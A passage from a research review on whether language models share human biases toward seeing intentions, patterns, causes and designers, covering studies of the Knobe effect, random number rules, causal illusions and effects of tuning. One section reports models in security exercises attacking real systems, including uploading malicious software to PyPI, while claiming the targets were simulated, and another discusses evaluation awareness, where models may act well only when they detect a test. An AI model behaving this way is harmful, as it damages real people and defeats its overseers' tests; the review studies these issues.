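The surplus virtue may also have a simpler explanation: the model agrees with pleasant statements about a person who has just done something commendable, such as that Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing or to help others, whatever it has inferred about his motives. A general habit of agreeing can't explain the result, since the same model disagreed with the statements about malice. Asking the model how strong each motive was, or which of two was stronger, would make it harder for it to attribute every virtue to him at once.

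### People as rational choosers

Models also tend to overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used records of human choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, and asked models to predict what a participant would choose. A classic standard of rational choice is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For instance, a 50% chance of 10 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars.

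When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The other models showed the same tendency, which was stronger in more capable models, with correlations ranging from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Without written reasoning, the pattern disappeared (0.28 for GPT-4o). When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and happened to be closer to what people do, which suggests that the model doesn't simply calculate the better gamble regardless of who is choosing.

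A second task ran in the opposite direction, with an observer seeing someone pick one of several sets of objects and having to infer what that person likes. Across 47 such choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. Like GPT-4o, people interpret others' choices as if they were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. This is one of the clearer cases of a human habit in a language model. It is close to the intentionality bias because both involve treating what a person did as a deliberate step towards something the person wanted.

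The gambling task doesn't show whether models take the habit further than people do, because Liu and colleagues compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices, not with other people's predictions. They suggest that editing may contribute, since it removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from books and articles. Wu and Shi see a parallel with their own result, because in both cases models idealise the people they are asked to simulate. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the gambling task with current ones.

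### An apple pie with feelings

Some early tests checked whether models can tell from language alone which things are animate, meaning alive and able to act. Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was about as good as people at preferring sentences such as "Tanya admires Melanie" to "Music admires Melanie".

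Another test used stories in which an object behaves like a person. In one, a granny chats with an apple pie about recipes and then cheats it out of a secret. In the original experiment, people's brain responses showed surprise at the first mention of such an object, but soon became similar to their responses to a human character. The models instead rated their own surprise from 0 to 30, which is a poor substitute for a brain response. Their ratings also fell as the story went on, but only the largest models' ratings ended up level with those for human characters. Models readily attribute minds to objects when the text already does, but accepting a talking pie in a story is not a mistake, so these stories can't test for false alarms.

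### Rosset's sentences

The most direct written test of the intentionality bias would use Rosset's sentences, such as "She broke the vase", and ask whether the person acted on purpose or by accident. No published study seems to have given these sentences to a language model. Researchers could read the probability of each answer directly from an open model, as Wu and Shi did with ratings, instead of asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

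The existing results support conflicting predictions. The exaggerated Knobe effect suggests that models would call harmful acts deliberate, including breaking a vase or setting a house on fire. The whistleblower studies suggest that models will avoid assuming a bad motive when nothing in the text hints at one, and so will call the same acts accidents. The chairman story does contain such a hint, because the chairman says he doesn't care, and Gemma attributed malice as soon as it had read about a grudge. If models depend on such hints, they should mostly answer "accident" to a bare sentence about harm and "on purpose" when a grudge is mentioned first.

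To test this, researchers would have to add to Rosset's sentences harmless and helpful acts that can also happen by accident, such as waking a neighbour in time for a train. A general intentionality bias would produce too many "on purpose" answers for every kind of act. A bias toward charitable answers would produce too many for helpful acts and too few for harmful ones, so a model with that bias could appear less prone to intentionality bias than people if tested only on Rosset's sentences. Researchers would also need new human data, because people have not rated the added sentences and attempts to replicate Rosset's own result have been mixed.

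## Patterns and designers inferred where there are none

A list of random numbers has no rule behind it, unlike the stories about whistleblowers, which contain people whose motives a reader can get wrong. A model that states a rule for such a list has invented it. In a 2025 experiment, five models stated rules for most random lists, but four of them did so far less often when the prompt allowed the answer "random". A model can also find a rule without concluding that someone made it. Models come closest to inferring a designer when they call a real conversation a test. One model did so for about 5 percent of ordinary chats, while in another study models did so for about half of the coding sessions they judged.

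### Rules for random numbers

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed models five numbers from each of 724 sequences and asked them to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 answered directly, while o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned first. The sequences were of four kinds:

- 262 followed a simple rule. Each number was the previous one plus or times a fixed amount, or the gaps between numbers grew steadily.
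- 262 followed one of the same rules, except that one number was off by 1.
- 100 rose by random steps of 1 to 10.
- 100 consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99.

The model o3 then judged whether each explanation fitted the numbers. In a trial, it had agreed with the researchers on whether an explanation was acceptable in 20 of 21 cases.

The models explained the regular sequences well, except that GPT-4.1 explained only 36 percent of those with growing gaps. For the random lists, Ishikawa and colleagues accepted either a rule that fitted all five numbers or a statement that the list was random. The models gave one or the other 27 percent of the time. For the list 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This rule gives the second number correctly, since 54 reversed is 45 and 45 plus 29 is 74, but it fails on the third,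 because 47 minus 29 is 18, not 24. Other rules that o3 and o4-mini invented drew on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

The 27 percent includes some rules that fit by luck. For the sequence 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3's rule was that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, while the fourth is 24 more than the second. The rule fits these five numbers, but a random process produced them, so the sixth would almost certainly break it. A strict count of false alarms should include such answers.

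In a second version of the prompt, Ishikawa and colleagues told the models they could call a list random if they found no significant regularity. The table shows how often each model stated a rule for the 100 random lists, and how often that rule did not fit the list.

| Model | Any rule, first prompt | Wrong rule, first prompt | Any rule, "random" allowed | Wrong rule, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
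| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 92% | 17% | 17% |
| o3 | 72% | 48% | 13% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 57% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 14% | 14% |

For four of the five models, the request for a regularity evidently caused most of the false alarms. When the prompt allowed them to say there was no rule, these models reported rules less readily but were no worse at explaining the regular sequences. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept inventing rules even when given that option, which is the best evidence in the study of a bias beyond following instructions.

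The permission also made o4-mini too likely to call a sequence random when only one number was out of place. It never did this with the first prompt, but with the second it did so for 31 percent of the lists that almost rise by a fixed amount and 59 percent of those whose gaps almost grow steadily. Ishikawa and colleagues count these answers as successes, but a list such as 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 plainly goes up in eights until the last number.

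Ishikawa and colleagues take their title from Francis Bacon, who in 1620 described a human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is. They argue that the models share this tendency, partly because the models often gave the simple rule for a sequence that broke that rule. That is a different kind of mistake, because the model has overlooked an exception to a real pattern. They also note that o3, acting as judge, rejected 48 of the 72 rules it had proposed for random lists, and they infer that it states rules it recognises as false. But the judging prompt described how each list came about, and o3 did not have that information when it proposed the rules.

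The study has no human comparison group, and people asked to explain "the regularity" would probably also look hard for a regularity. Newer models have replaced all five.

### Causes where there is only coincidence

Some studies test whether models see causes where there are none, which is closer to seeing purposes than finding rules in numbers is. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) tested whether GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro presented correlations as causes when writing news headlines. Claude did so least. The models made the error more often when the prompt included the mistaken causal belief, especially GPT-4o mini. However, a headline is weak evidence of what a model would conclude if asked, because headline writers shorten and dramatise.

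Much the same group followed this with a direct question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, used a standard psychological task in which a treatment makes no difference. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't. The usual measure of the pill's effect is the difference between the two recovery rates:

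ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

The same three models read 1,000 patient lists with a ΔP of zero, each covering 20 to 100 patients, and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (did not work) to 100 (worked completely). Over ten runs, the average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Psychologists treat any rating above 0 in this task as an illusion of causality.

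Those averages probably overstate the illusion. When the right answer is at the bottom of the scale, every error pushes the average up, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. Claude's and Gemini's median ratings were both 50, the middle of the scale. The study included no treatments that worked, so it can't show how sensitive the models are to a real effect. A model might also miscount when given a list of 100 patients, and giving it the four totals would rule that out.

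Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation, because the models rated invented treatments, such as "Glimber medicine", as high as or slightly higher than the real ones named in some lists. Knowing that a real treatment works, as paracetamol does for fever, would justify a rating above zero whatever the list shows.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* compares models with people and includes controls with stronger and weaker evidence. One of its three tasks, called "conspiracy belief", uses two short stories. In the first, your boss and a coworker exchange far more emails than usual the day before you learn you were not promoted. In the second, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same guesthouse, and later all three companies raise their prices. Readers rate how far the events may be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with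 4 labelled "uncertain".

People's ratings averaged 4.34, and the nine models' ratings averaged 5.37. The researchers also changed the evidence for four of the models. In one version, the promotion decision came before the emails. In another, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee. They changed the guesthouse story in the same two ways.

| | Evidence against a link | Original stories | Evidence for a link |
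|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 4.34 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The models' ratings clearly depend on the evidence, so the high ratings for the original stories mostly reflect how little evidence is enough to produce them. It is less clear that 4 is the right rating. A burst of emails just before a decision is some evidence of a link, and an author rarely includes a detail for no reason in a story of five or six sentences. The psychologists who wrote these stories included the emails to suggest a connection. Training on a great deal of fiction may simply lead models to treat details as meaningful. But people also know that details in stories tend to matter, and they still gave lower ratings. When the models reasoned in writing first, their ratings fell from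 about 24 percent above the human average to 11 percent above it.

In another task, people and models read about the behaviour of two groups of animals, then chose a teammate from one of them. The larger group had done 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group 9 and 4. Because the ratio is the same, the study treats an even split between the groups as unbiased. People chose the smaller group 46 percent of the time, and the models 15 percent.

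This could be sensible, because more evidence of good behaviour justifies slightly more confidence. If a reader starts with no opinion about either group, a standard Bayesian estimate of the chance that the next deed is good is 19/28 (67.9 percent) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7 percent) for the smaller one. A model that always chose the group with the higher estimate would choose the larger group every time. But when the larger group had a worse record, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, its estimate fell to 65.4 percent, and four models still chose the smaller group only 22 to 35 percent of the time. They seem to have responded more to the number of good deeds than to the proportion.

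### From order to a maker

None of these results shows a model inferring a designer. A model can spot the doubling in 2, 4, 8, 16 without inferring whether the sequence came from a puzzle book or from dividing cells. Seeing a causal connection doesn't require seeing a plan either. In the email story, the coworker could be "connected" to the lost promotion because the boss had chosen the coworker for it and written to say so. The guesthouse story hints at a secret agreement to raise prices, but models are asked only whether the visits are connected to the reader's profits.

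To test for designer inference, researchers could ask a model separately whether something is ordered and whether someone made it, using cases where only one is true. For example, repeated freezing and thawing in cold regions can sort stones into rings that look as if someone had laid them out.

| Stones | Is there a pattern? | Did someone arrange them? |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | No | No |
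| Rings formed by frost | Yes | No |
| Rings laid out by a person | Yes | Yes |

The test needs the natural rings because, with only random and designed items, a model that treated all order as design would get every answer right. If a model answers that someone arranged the frost rings, it has inferred a designer from order alone. A model that reports rings among the random stones has made the same mistake as in the number study, and its answer about a maker may just follow from that.

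The natural and artificial rings would have to be equally regular, because great regularity is a reasonable clue to human work. Half of the questions should ask whether the stones got into position without anyone's help, to control for a tendency to answer "yes". The prompt should say that a third of the items are artificial. Models may also recognise frost rings from geology textbooks, so some items should describe unfamiliar processes on an invented planet. People would need to judge the same items for comparison.

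The question would also have to be about the stones, not the text describing them. Someone chose every item in the test, including the random ones, so a model that replies "this was set up on purpose" is right about the test even if it is wrong about the stones.

### Real conversations taken for tests

Models sometimes make this kind of remark during a task. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that a sentence in its input might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness, and they worry about it because a test is useless if the model behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

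Most of this work measures how well models recognise tests. A bias towards seeing a designer would instead show up when a model mistakes a real conversation for a test. The first dedicated benchmark, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated it in *EvalDetectBench* with newer tests and more varied examples of real use. Both papers report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model reached 0.83 in the 2025 benchmark, and Li and colleagues' 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

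These scores measure sensitivity but not the threshold. If a model became more suspicious of every transcript by the same amount, its AUROC would not change. Li and colleagues chose the measure for that reason, because asking "Was the above conversation an evaluation?" may itself make a model more suspicious. AUROC helps keep that effect from distorting their comparison of models, but it can't show whether a model is too quick to suspect an evaluation, which is the bias at issue here.

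One of their side experiments does give false-alarm rates. Six models answered two questions about each of a set of real coding sessions that users had made public. On average, they called these sessions evaluations about half the time. The rate was 41 percent when the assistant in the session was Claude Opus 4.5, 53 percent when it was a GPT model and 60 percent when it was a Gemini model. The rate was nearly the same whether or not the assistant came from the judging model's own developer.

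To find the source of these differences, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and the assistant's first reply. The models called 57 to 72 percent of these fragments evaluations. When each model replaced the reply with one of its own, the rate fell to between 39 and 49 percent. The user's request was identical in both versions, so the models' suspicion came partly from how the original assistant wrote, which is weak evidence of whether a person needed help.

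The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two test collections, one of software tasks and one of office work. When asked whether the motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it answered "measure performance" at most 5 percent of the time. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it answered "benchmark" more than 89 percent of the time. These answers need not conflict, because test builders often reuse real work. A bug report written to get a fault repaired can later become a test item. The question "what is this for?" can then refer to the original purpose or the present one, as it can with the drinking straws that a community now uses as wind chimes.

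Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a far lower rate of false alarms in a much larger sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify about 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations and the transcripts from several sets of tests. It mistook 5.38 percent of the real conversations for evaluations, and it correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each set of tests.

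Even the 5.38 percent may be too high. Williams and colleagues mention that many of the false alarms involved users informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The model was right that the users trying out its abilities were testing it, and the school assignments were tests that a teacher had designed for a student. GPT-5.2's reasoning also suggested that it relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, which school assignments share.

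It isn't clear which figure is more typical. The larger study left out coding sessions and used one model as the judge, while Li and colleagues used only coding sessions for this experiment and averaged over six judges. Coding sessions may look more like tests because many tests of AI agents are coding tasks. Asking the same models the same questions about both kinds of conversation would show how much of the difference comes from the type of conversation.

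Models seldom mention unprompted that they suspect a test. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning in real conversations, and found references to being in an alignment test in 0.018 percent of conversations. Reasoning of any kind about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12 percent. An earlier OpenAI study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. But a model may register the difference between a test and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained linear probes on the activations of six models, and the probes could tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

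### Real targets taken for staged ones

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during security exercises, and some wrote that the systems were simulated. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving Claude models. The prompts said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models therefore got the idea of a staged world from the prompts, and the question is how they treated the evidence against it.

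Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python programs. Anthropic later showed the same computer outputs, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a full replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

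A model's statements about being in a simulation may not explain its behavior. Anthropic first reported that the models apparently attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but withdrew that explanation because it relied on the models' own statements. When researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

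The UK AI Security Institute ran into a similar problem after Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test in July 2026. The developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. It should have fallen if the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target was staged. These incidents are therefore poor evidence of a bias towards seeing designers.

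### When suspicion is reasonable

A language model would often be right to suspect that most of what it encounters is a test, though a person who suspected this of daily events would be badly wrong. This is because in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good results, developers give the model tasks that come with some way of scoring the answer, and someone built nearly all of these tasks.

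OpenAI found that reasoning about tests can increase during this stage. Over a period of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The model also reasoned more about hidden checks and rewards, even in a setting where its reasoning did not get longer. These suspicions were mostly accurate, since the situations really were tests. If the model carried them over into real use, it would be overextending them rather than imitating a human bias.

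Whether a false-alarm rate shows bias depends on how common tests are. Let p be the share of tests among the conversations a model judges, H its hit rate and F its false-alarm rate. Its false alarms outnumber its correct ones when

(1 − p) × F > p × H

Beyond this point, a model would make fewer mistakes if it never suspected a test. This limit is generous, so a model that judges well should stay well below it. The table gives the highest tolerable F for a model that recognises 99 percent of tests, about the share GPT-5.2 recognised.

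| Share of tests | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.2's rate of 5.38 percent would be excessive wherever fewer than about one conversation in twenty is a test. Tests are probably rarer than that in ordinary ChatGPT use, although the rate also includes users who really were trying out the model. The coding result is harder to defend as a sensible guess about real use. Even if the models recognised every test, calling half of the real sessions tests would exceed the limit unless at least a third of all sessions were tests. Li and colleagues' full collection contained more tests than real conversations (413 against 333), but their questions did not state the proportion.

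These limits apply when both mistakes are equally bad. In the evolutionary account of why people see agents so readily, a false alarm does less harm than missing a real agent. For a model that can act on real computers, a false alarm is the worse mistake, because treating a real system as staged may harm someone, while treating a test as real usually does little harm. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed test, the limits in the table fall to a tenth of their values. A model that handles real systems should therefore conclude that they are part of a test only when the evidence is strong.

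Researchers could separate a learned expectation from a bias by telling the model what share of the transcripts are tests, as Laubrock did with the shares of texts written by people and AI. If the prompt says 20 percent are tests, a model should call fewer than a quarter of the real sessions tests, and it should call more of them tests when the stated share is 80 percent. A model that still called half of the real sessions tests under the first prompt would be ignoring the stated share. Researchers should also have people judge the same transcripts. If people also took half of the coding sessions for tests, the sessions probably just look like tests.

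## Whether the bias comes from pretraining or post-training

Nearly all the results so far come from tuned models, so they can't be used to tell which stage of training produced the biases. A few studies compare the stages or change one of them. In one, tuning turned a barely visible Knobe effect into a large one. In another, the choice of base model predicted a tuned model's biases better than the choice of tuning data did. In a third, undoing the safety training of three models made them attribute more mind to wind, televisions and animals. Post-training therefore strengthens some of these judgments and weakens others, and some of those it strengthens may already have been weakly present in the base model. It is still unknown whether those came from human writing, because none of these studies changed the text that the base models learned from.

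### Intention ratings before and after tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli gave 80 short stories to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In each story, as in the one about the chairman, someone knows an act will have a side effect and doesn't care. The side effect is harmful in 40 stories and helpful in the other 40. In one harmful story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, although he knows it will kill babies. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether the person had intentionally caused the side effect. Each model rated every story 283 times, to match the number of participants in an earlier human study.

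| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human averages come from a different study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories. Raimondi and colleagues found the same growth in three other models. The gap rose from −0.05 to 1.70 in Llama 3.2 1B, from −0.09 to 3.08 in Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in Gemma 2 27B. They concluded that the models learn the bias during tuning.

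Tuning also raised the ratings for helpful side effects, by 1.20 points in Llama, 2.84 in Mistral and 1.84 in Gemma 2 9B. This increase matters more for the intentionality bias than the gap does, because the three tuned models rated side effects as more intentional whether they were good or bad. All three also rated helpful side effects well above people's 4.47. In Gemma 2 27B, however, tuning lowered the rating for helpful side effects from 4.44 to 3.76.

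A rating of 6 for a helpful side effect isn't clearly a false alarm, because the person in the story knew what would happen. The set has no stories about plain accidents. If a tuned model gave a higher rating than its base model to a story where Bill didn't know his gadget was dangerous, that would be better evidence that tuning makes models attribute intent without good reason.

### Copying activations from the base model

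Raimondi and colleagues then looked for the part of the tuned model that produces the gap, using a technique called layer patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which receives the activations from the layer before it and passes on an updated version. A tuned model has the same layers as its base model, so activations from one fit into the other. The procedure was as follows:

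1. Run a story through the base model and record the activations after one layer.
2. Put these activations into the tuned model in place of its own after the same layer.
3. Let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation, and read off the rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the gap, then repeat the whole procedure for each of the other layers.

Patching the best layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. In the tuned models, activations for harmful and helpful stories differed most in the middle and late layers. Raimondi and colleagues concluded that the bias is located in a small set of layers and that patching one of them removes it.

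That conclusion is too strong. The activations after layer 20, for example, already contain the results of layers 1 to 20, so replacing them is like running the base model for the first 20 layers and the tuned model for the rest. A late patch therefore leaves very little of the tuned model, and the base model had almost no gap to begin with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all three patched models scored closer to the base model than to the tuned model, which fits this reading. For Llama, the patched model scored 64.4 percent, the base model 63.4 and the tuned model 68.1.

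A gap of zero is also ambiguous, since a model that answered 5 to everything would have one too. The two average ratings behind each patched gap would show whether this had happened. To test whether a single layer matters, researchers could replace only what that layer adds to the activations and keep the earlier layers' contributions unchanged. Patching in the other direction, from the tuned model into the base model, would show where the gap first appears.

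### What a base model's ratings mean

The case against pretraining as the source depends on the small gaps between base models' answers for harm and help stories, which are hard to interpret. Given a story, a question and the word "Answer:", a base model may continue as a careful survey respondent would, or a careless one, or it may not treat the text as a survey at all. Numbers chosen at random from 0 to 10 would average 5 for both kinds of story and show no gap, and the averages for the three base models in the table are between 3.55 and 5.59. The base models may treat harm and help alike, or their answers may carry little information.

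Wu and Shi ran into this problem when they gave the whistleblower story to the base version of Gemma 4 12B. To get usable ratings, they had to drop the instruction to answer with a single number, add four example ratings from an unrelated survey, and end the prompt with a space so that the model wouldn't produce one before the digit. The ratings still covered a very narrow range. Texts that stated a motive and texts that stated its opposite were only 0.45 to 0.50 points apart on the six-point scale, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 points in the tuned model. Wu and Shi therefore judged the comparison of base and tuned ratings uninformative.

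These figures allow a rough check on the Knobe result. The base model's spread was a little under a fifth of the tuned model's. If tuning only stretched the scale by that factor, the tuned gaps of 1.60, 1.67 and 3.83 should correspond to base gaps of about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The actual base gaps were 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51. Stretching could therefore account for most of the growth in Llama and Gemma 2 9B, but less of it in Mistral. It explains less in the three further models, whose base gaps should be about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 but were −0.05, −0.09 and 0.39. The check is crude because the factor comes from a different model, prompt and scale. It suggests that tuning did strengthen the effect, though by less than the growth in the raw gaps.

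Difficulty with numbers doesn't fully explain the base models' narrow range. In a preliminary test, the base version of Gemma 4 rated "Dr Bauer is a physician" at 5.48 and "Dr Bauer is a fish" at 2.30, a difference of 3.18 points, compared with 3.90 for the tuned version. The base model could use most of the scale when a statement was plainly true or absurd, so its narrower range on the texts about motives may reflect greater uncertainty about what they implied.

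Wu and Shi's probe can also be used to compare the base and tuned models, because it reads activations and doesn't need a rating. Its readings for malice in the base model were between −0.40 and −0.31, where 0 corresponds to texts that state the opposite motive. These were no higher than the tuned model's readings, so there is no sign that the base model represented the whistleblower as malicious and that tuning removed this, although only two layers of the base model passed the checks for this probe.

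A better test would avoid ratings and use the one thing pretraining teaches, which is how probable a continuation is. After each story, researchers could compare the probabilities of two endings:

preference = ln[P("on purpose" | story) / P("by accident" | story)]

One of these phrases may be more common in text generally, but subtracting the model's preference on a helpful story from its preference on the matching harmful one largely cancels out that advantage. The same measure works for tuned models, so the two versions would at least be compared on the same test.

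If such a test confirmed that the Knobe effect appears only after tuning, the result would be evidence that the model didn't learn it by imitating the pretraining text. The model could still have inherited the bias from human raters, because their preferences guide post-training. A rater who thinks Bill killed the babies intentionally will prefer an answer that agrees.

The gap could also have been latent in the base model. Tuning only on mathematics and programming would help tell these possibilities apart, because such data contain almost no moral judgments to copy. If the gap still appeared, tuning must have brought out something that was already there.

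### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky looked for latent biases of this kind. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and tuned each one separately on Tulu-2, the instruction data developers had used for OLMo, and on Flan, the data they had used for T5. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random settings to account for chance. Similar biases in models with the same base would suggest that the biases come from pretraining, while similar biases in models tuned on the same data would suggest that they come from the instruction data.

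Belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, is one example. The table gives the scores for logically valid arguments. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model has the human bias.

| Base model | Before tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model showed much bias. After tuning, both versions of OLMo were biased in one direction and both versions of T5 in the opposite direction, regardless of which data they were tuned on. The base model therefore determined the direction of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias from pretraining that tuning turns into an observed one.

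The Knobe results could have the same explanation. Raimondi and colleagues compared each model before and after tuning, which shows when the effect appears, while Itzhak and colleagues compared tuned models with each other, which shows why they differ. The two studies don't contradict each other, because pretraining could play a large role even if a base model shows only a small gap.

Nobody seems to have done the swap with the Knobe stories. The existing gaps differ by model family. They are 1.60 and 1.70 for the tuned Llama models and between 3.08 and 6.07 for the tuned Gemma models. But the two families differ in both pretraining and tuning data. Tuning the base versions of both families on the same data would show whether pretraining or tuning data accounts for the difference.

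Across all 32 biases they tested, Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining mattered more than instruction data, by a clear but modest margin. They scored how well the models formed groups, from 0 for no grouping to 1 for tight, well-separated groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random groups scored 0.01. Most of the variation between models therefore doesn't fit either grouping well. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned.

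The study's "pretraining" category also combines training text, model size and network design. OLMo and T5 differ in all three, and any of them could explain why their biases differ. The tuning data consisted only of instructions and responses, so the study leaves out training on human preferences, the part of post-training most likely to reward a flattering or moralising answer.

Its results also provide little evidence about seeing agency. Of the 32 tests, 30 come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which selected biases that management research often mentions and set every test in a manager's decision. One of the 30 biases is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. Its average score was between −0.07 and 0.03 in Itzhak and colleagues' four combinations, so there was practically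 no bias to trace. It also ranked 28th of the 30 biases when Malberg and colleagues tested 20 tuned models. This may only mean that a manager's decision is a poor setting for detecting it.

### Minds in mountains and televisions

Asking models whether mountains and televisions have minds is a more direct test. Developers often train chatbots not to claim consciousness or feelings, since such claims can mislead users. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026), Kim, Street and colleagues examined whether safety training also changes how models answer questions about the minds of other things. They compared the tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with copies whose safety training they had largely undone.

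On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated such things as how far a car has free will, a cheetah experiences emotions or the wind has intentions. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from July, reports the averages in the first three columns below. The human figures come from 500 Americans, who weren't asked about human minds. The last column shows how much the ratings rose in the March study, where the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

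| What the models rated | Tuned | Safety training undone | People | Rise in March study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked | 2.07 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 | 2.28 |
| Cars, robots, televisions and other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| Mountains, wind, trees and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 | 1.62 |
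| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | not asked | 0.74 |

The rows for technology and natural things come closest to measuring false alarms, because few scientists would credit a television with emotions or a mountain with free will. With their safety training intact, the models on average match people almost exactly on both, but no single model does. For natural things, Llama averaged 5.73, more than twice the human figure, while Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B showed hardly any of the tendency, averaging 0.76 and 0.41.

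Undoing the safety training raised the ratings in all three models. Kim and colleagues describe this as a shift toward human levels, but that is true only for animals. For the other three groups that people rated, the models' ratings moved further from human ratings.

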